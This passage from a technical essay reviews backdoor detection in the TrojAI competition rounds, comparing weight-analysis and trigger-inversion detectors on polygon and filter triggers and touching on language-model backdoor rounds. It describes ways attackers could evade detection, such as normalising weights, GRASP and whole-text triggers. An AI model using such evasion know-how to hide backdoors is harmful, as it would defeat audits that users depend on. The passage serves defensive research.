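Ex-Ray compares neurons rather than pixels, so the same reasoning applies to patches and filters. Reese and colleagues report that it improved accuracy by 17% to 41% for ABS and by 25% for Neural Cleanse. It is weak against planted triggers that resemble the target class, since the test would classify them as natural.

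Round 4 followed in February 2021, with 1,007 training models and 288 each for testing and holdout. SRI International's TopoTrigger, one detector evaluated on it, narrowed the search for triggers, whereas FeatureRE widened it. TopoTrigger favoured patches made of few connected pieces, then passed the candidates to a classifier trained on known clean and poisoned models. This suits polygons, but it again relies on the assumption that filters violate. The programme held no further image-classification round until September 2022.

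### Trojan Signatures: skip the trigger

A detector that doesn't reconstruct the trigger doesn't need to assume its shape. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues looked only at the network's last layer, which has one row of weights per class. The network scores a class by multiplying each internal feature by the matching weight in that class's row and adding the results.

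During training, a picture labelled "speed limit sign" adds a multiple of its features to the speed limit row of weights, and pictures with other labels subtract from it. In most architectures these features are never negative. If an attacker relabels triggered pictures of every class as speed limit signs, features from every class add to that row, while each other row gains only from pictures of its own class. The target class should therefore end up with an unusually high average weight.

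To test for this, the method averages each row and calculates

Q = (highest average − second highest) / (highest average − lowest).

In a hypothetical model with eight classes, the highest average is 0.006, the second highest is −0.004 and the lowest is −0.012. Q is then 0.010 / 0.018, or about 0.56. For eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, so the method flags the model. The method needs no images and very little computation.

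Fields and colleagues tested the method on 174 poisoned and 502 clean models from Round 2, using only backdoors that worked on every class. A single-source trigger would bring the features of just one extra class into the target's row, so there would be much less reason to expect an outlier. They reported results for polygon and filter triggers separately.

| Clean models flagged | Polygon models missed | Filter models missed |
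|---|---|---|
| about 4% | 2% | 19.7% |
| about 9% | 1.0% | 16.3% |

Filters were clearly harder for this method, even though it makes no assumption about patches. One likely reason is that its derivation assumes most features of the original picture survive the trigger. A small polygon leaves most of the sign visible, but a filter changes the whole picture. The amount of poisoned data also correlated more strongly with Q for filter models (0.51) than for polygon models (0.27), so a lightly poisoned filter model could easily go unnoticed.

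According to the paper's text, the method misses 2% of filter models when it flags 9% of clean ones. The paper's table contradicts this, showing that the method has to flag 44.6% of clean models to miss as few as 4.7% of filter models. The table is more believable because many filter models had low values of Q, according to the same text. The figures in the paper's introduction, 98% of poisoned models detected with under 4% false alarms, match its results for polygon models only.

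ABS makes it hard to accept Fields and colleagues' further claim that their method was "the first to be able to detect [filters] with such high accuracy". Two years earlier, ABS had recovered working triggers for Nashville and Gotham backdoors from one clean picture per class, and its developers already described these filters as simple attacks. By December 2020, other researchers also classed such filters as simple, detectable triggers. The results from ABS and from Fields and colleagues are not directly comparable, because Round 2 had five filters and far more varied networks than the ABS experiments. But the newer method missed 16% of filter models and flagged 9% of clean ones, which is no clear advance in accuracy. The stronger claim for it is that it needs less computation. ABS had to test every neuron and then search for a trigger, while Fields and colleagues needed only the averages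 of one layer's weights.

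## The 2022 round and the 2026 final report: filters prove easier to detect

NIST returned to image classification in September 2022 with Round 11. Majurski (2022), in *image-classification-sep2022 (Round11) is Live on the Leaderboard*, wrote that the round was meant to capture the teams' progress since Round 4. Reese and colleagues analysed the results and found that good detectors missed polygon backdoors more often than filter backdoors. In Round 2, by contrast, Fields and colleagues' weight test had missed more filter models than polygon models, and in Round 3 the two had been about equally hard for *TAD*'s detector.

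### Round 11: conditional and spurious triggers

NIST's documentation for the round, *image-classification-sep2022*, lists 288 training models, 216 test models and 216 holdout models, half of them poisoned. The models sorted invented traffic signs into up to about 130 classes. Their architectures were ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that divides the image into squares and learns how they relate. Detectors had 15 minutes per model.

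Poisoned models had one, two or four triggers, each a polygon or a filter, and clean models had none. Many triggers worked only under a spatial, spectral or texture condition. A spatial condition, which applied only to polygons, required the right position. For example, a yellow square might make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign only when it sat at the lower left of the sign. A spectral condition required the right colour for a polygon or the right filter for a filter trigger, so the Kelvin filter might set off the backdoor when the Gotham filter did not. A texture condition required the right surface texture.

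NIST also added many more spurious triggers, which look like triggers but have no effect. The model builders put them into the training pictures in a form that did not meet the condition, or into the training pictures of clean models, and left the labels correct. A clean model could have been trained on many pictures with yellow squares. NIST hoped this would make the real triggers more specific. It presumably also made trigger searches harder, since a rough imitation of the trigger would be less likely to work.

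A change in how the models were trained also helped the detectors. In the early rounds, Reese and colleagues explain, the model builders trained every network from its own random starting point, so even two clean networks had very different weights. The builders later adapted publicly available pre-trained networks to the traffic signs, which changed the weights only slightly. Detectors could then compare two models of the same architecture weight by weight.

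### How the analysts found the difference

Reese and colleagues studied which properties of a model make its backdoor hard to detect. They treated each detector as a black box and compared its outputs with the settings NIST had used to build the models. They kept only detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5, a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and results for more than half the models. In Round 11, 96 detectors from six teams qualified, with a mean ROC-AUC of 0.924. The researchers started with 141 recorded settings for 216 models and kept 66 after dropping the irrelevant and redundant ones.

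For each detector, the analysts trained a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the settings, to predict which models the detector would classify correctly. A tree might show, for example, that a detector often fails on models with no filter trigger and fewer than 15 classes. The analysts then calculated Shapley values and partial dependence for each tree. Shapley values divide each of the tree's predictions into contributions from the individual settings, and the average size of a setting's contributions measures its importance. Partial dependence is the tree's average prediction when one setting is given the same value in every model and the other settings are left unchanged. The analysts used both to measure the size of an effect, and checked its direction against the detectors' actual accuracy.

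When the number of filter triggers was zero, the partial dependence measure rose by 10% on average. Detectors' accuracy is easier to interpret, and it was more than 20% lower on poisoned models without a filter trigger than on those with one. The number of classes also had a fairly large effect, with 76% accuracy on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on models with more.

The trees reproduced the detectors' results with an F1 score of 97% (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of findings that are right). This close fit is unsurprising, because the analysts let the trees grow to any depth and apparently computed the score on data that included the models the trees had learned from. The accuracy gap of more than 20% seems to come from a direct count, in which case it does not depend on the trees.

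Reese and colleagues list both polygons and localized filters, which recolour only part of the picture, as harder to detect than whole-image filters. They suggest that transforming the whole image may evade detection less effectively than a subtle local change. If localized filters are about as hard to detect as polygons, difficulty depends on how much of the picture the trigger changes rather than on whether it recolours or replaces pixels. But the analysis gives no separate accuracy figure for localized filters, and NIST's documentation for the round does not mention them.

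### Mostly weight analysis, or mostly inversion?

A result reported for detectors in general could hold for only one kind of detector. The final report's chapters on weight analysis and trigger inversion identify the likely method for only some of the 96 detectors.

| Team | Detectors analysed | Mean ROC-AUC | Likely method in Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta | 32 | 0.936 | unclear |
| PL-GIFT | 19 | 0.959 | unclear |
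| ICSI-2 | 18 | 0.911 | weight analysis |
| Perspecta-IUB | 16 | 0.889 | weight analysis |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | 9 | 0.905 | unclear; inversion in earlier image rounds |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 2 | 0.880 | one inversion, one weight gradients |

The entries for ICSI-2 and Perspecta-IUB are inferences. The weight analysis chapter describes how both groups compute statistics of each layer's weights and train a classifier on them, but it gives no Round 11 scores for either group. IUB also has inversion results, though none in the tables after January 2022.

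The two SRI detectors can be identified from their scores. SRI reported a ROC-AUC of 0.86 for trigger inversion in this round and 0.90 for a method that examines the gradients of the weights on triggered pictures. Their average of 0.88 matches the team's mean in the analysis. SRI's plain weight analysis scored 0.68, too low to qualify. SRI's inversion result is the only one listed for Round 11.

About a third of the detectors probably used weight analysis, at least one probably used inversion, and the methods of 60 are uncertain. Reese and colleagues plot the effect of filter triggers by team but not by method, so their finding is not evidence that trigger inversion had solved the filter problem.

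A weight method, also described in its own paper, *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), has the best Round 11 score in either chapter, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 against 0.96 for the best other detector. It subtracts a reference model's weights from those of the model under test, which for Round 11 would leave mainly the changes made in adapting the network to traffic signs. It then rescales the differences, selects the 25 weight tensors (blocks of weights) that best separate known poisoned models from clean ones, and takes the 1,000 most informative individual weights from those tensors. Finally, it fits a logistic regression, which adds up these weights with learned coefficients and converts the total into a probability. The method needs no knowledge of the trigger and never runs the model.

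### Why a whole-image change might leave a larger trace

A likely explanation is that training has to change more of the network for it to recognise a filter than a polygon. To detect a yellow square, the network may need only a few internal features that respond to a small patch of one colour. A filter shifts the colours of the sky, the road and the sign together, and the network has to tell that shift apart from ordinary changes in light and weather. Learning to do this could alter many weights in the early layers, where networks process colour and simple edges. A classifier trained on weights could detect those changes. Reese and colleagues did not test this explanation.

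Some of their other measurements are consistent with it. They compared how Round 4 networks responded internally to clean and triggered pictures. For one sign, they searched an early layer of a ResNet101 for response patterns that occurred more than 100 times both in 2,500 clean pictures and in 2,500 pictures with the Kelvin filter. They found only 35 shared patterns, and almost none in the area of the sign.

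This shows that a filter changes the network's responses very broadly, but not that the weights carry an equally broad trace. A detector examining an unknown model cannot repeat the measurement because it has no triggered pictures. Polygon triggers also left marks in the early layers of the networks examined. Only four networks were examined, one of them clean.

The explanation does fit the earlier result from Trojan Signatures, which tested only the last layer. If filters leave their trace mainly in the early layers, a classifier with access to every layer could find what the last-layer test missed. A simple check would be to train one classifier on early layers and another on the last layer, then score each on polygon and filter models separately.

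### How much the finding can bear

The finding that filters are easier to detect comes only from detectors that already worked well on the round's mixture of triggers, and this selection favours the result. Suppose a detector ranks every polygon model above every clean one but can only guess on filter models, and each type makes up half the poisoned models. Its overall ROC-AUC is 0.75, halfway between 1 and 0.5, which is too low for the analysis to include it. A patch search that misses filters could easily be excluded this way.

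The 96 detectors are also not independent pieces of evidence, because they were all tested on the same models and came from six teams, which often resubmitted small variations. Between its 30th and 44th submissions in Round 11, one team improved its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26, mostly by adjusting the stated probabilities, while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966.

Multiple triggers complicate the comparison further, because a model with a filter could also contain a polygon. Suppose a third of the 108 poisoned models had one trigger, a third had two and a third had four, with each trigger equally likely to be a polygon or a filter. About 29 models would have only polygons, 29 only filters and 50 both. Models with a filter would average 2.6 triggers, compared with 1.5 for models without a filter. A detector might do better on models with filters because they contained more triggers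 to find.

The analysts found that the number of triggers shifted accuracy by at most 2%, which is evidence against this explanation. The explanation could still be right, because a decision tree can attribute the combined effect of two related settings to only one of them. In Round 4, one team's detectors were clearly sensitive to whether a model had a single trigger, with an average shift of about 8%. The same analysis showed no effect of trigger type.

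Polygons may also have become harder to detect, rather than filters becoming easier. Spatial conditions applied only to polygons, and texture conditions seem better suited to them too. However, the analysts reported little sensitivity to any particular trigger configuration. Running older detectors on the new models could have helped separate changes in the models from progress in the detectors. Reese and colleagues tried this, but the old detectors could not load the new models after updates to the PyTorch software library.

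It is also unclear how well the detectors would handle triggers they had not trained on. The teams had 288 labelled models from the same generating process as the test models, and earlier rounds show how much this can matter. Reese and colleagues ran detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models of all three rounds. ARM-UCSD's Round 3 detectors did well on Round 3 but poorly on the other two. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers improved over time. Its Round 2 detectors did poorly on Round 4, while some of its Round 4 detectors also did well on Round 2 and reasonably well on Round 3.

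The analysts also compared scores on the training, test and holdout models of Round 4. Detectors often did best on the training models, a sign of overfitting. They did no better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the teams had apparently not tuned their software to the hidden test set. But because the holdout models came from the same process, these scores don't measure how well a detector would handle an unfamiliar filter.

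The linear weight method's scores can depend heavily on how the models were made. In its basic form, the method scored between 0.96 and 1.0 on each of Round 11's three architectures. On models from another competition, trained from random starting weights, it scored 0.54 for a small digit classifier and 0.44 for a vision transformer, no better than guessing. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.90, but lowered the Round 11 score for ResNet50 from 1.0 to 0.80. With sorting, the method scored as high as 0.99 on small clothing classifiers when its training and test models had different triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. This is encouraging for detecting unfamiliar triggers, though neither of these was a filter.

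### Separate scores and combined methods

Developers should report detection rates for polygons and filters separately, preferably on models with a single trigger. An overall ROC-AUC of 0.924 does not show a gap of more than 20% between groups of poisoned models. For trigger inversion, developers should also report which changes the search can represent, since a failed search for a patch is weak evidence about whether a model has a filter trigger.

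Weight analysis and inversion have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both. Weight analysis needs a representative collection of clean and poisoned models for training, and it returns only a probability. Inversion can take a long time, but it can produce the trigger itself, which an analyst can test on clean pictures. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models by their weights first, then using inversion to verify the suspicious ones. For filter backdoors, inversion would need a search that can represent a filter. Otherwise, analysts should not clear a model that the weight classifier flagged just because the search failed.

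An attacker can also try to evade either method, by adjusting the weights to look normal or by making the trigger harder to find by optimization. An attack called GRASP makes the trigger harder to find by making the model's output change less sharply around triggered inputs, so the search loses the slope it follows.

Combining detectors has helped in practice. For Rounds 0 to 10, Reese and colleagues fed the outputs of each team's best submission into another classifier. Average cross-entropy improved in every round except Round 2, and in Round 4 it fell from 0.322 to 0.228. Some of the gain may have come from better-calibrated probabilities, because the combined classifier learned from labelled test models. The experiment also did not isolate the benefit of combining inversion with weight analysis.

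### Larger models and the missing text trigger

In the final report, Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew, although it needs much more computation. They judge that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available, and degrades significantly on large, complex ones. In a large network, a backdoor can be spread over many tiny weight changes, each indistinguishable from normal variation. A large network also has more weights to examine, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from.

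Detection difficulty depends on more than model size, even among image classifiers. Both teams that probably used weight analysis in Round 11 did worst on MobileNetV2, the smallest of the three architectures. Perspecta-IUB's accuracy was 67% on MobileNetV2 and 95% on ResNet50.

For large language models, the report's executive summary gives a pessimistic assessment of traditional detection methods in general, because the possible inputs are so numerous and the triggers so subtle. In the April 2024 round, however, a detector called BAIT achieved a perfect ROC-AUC by searching for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. The triggers and responses in that round were fixed phrases, and the test had only 12 models. In the October 2024 round, all submissions scored below 0.6.

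None of the text rounds included a counterpart to the filter. Reese and colleagues state that the programme did not explore triggers that change a whole text, and instead inserted words and short phrases into the input. Like polygons, these change only part of the input, and some detectors relied on that. PICCOLO, which ranked first in two of the text rounds, inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and uses optimization to work out which word it should be. A backdoor that responded to an entire message written in legal language, for example, would have no single inserted word to find. The TrojAI rounds did not test whether such a backdoor would leave a clearer trace in the weights, as filters may do in image classifiers.
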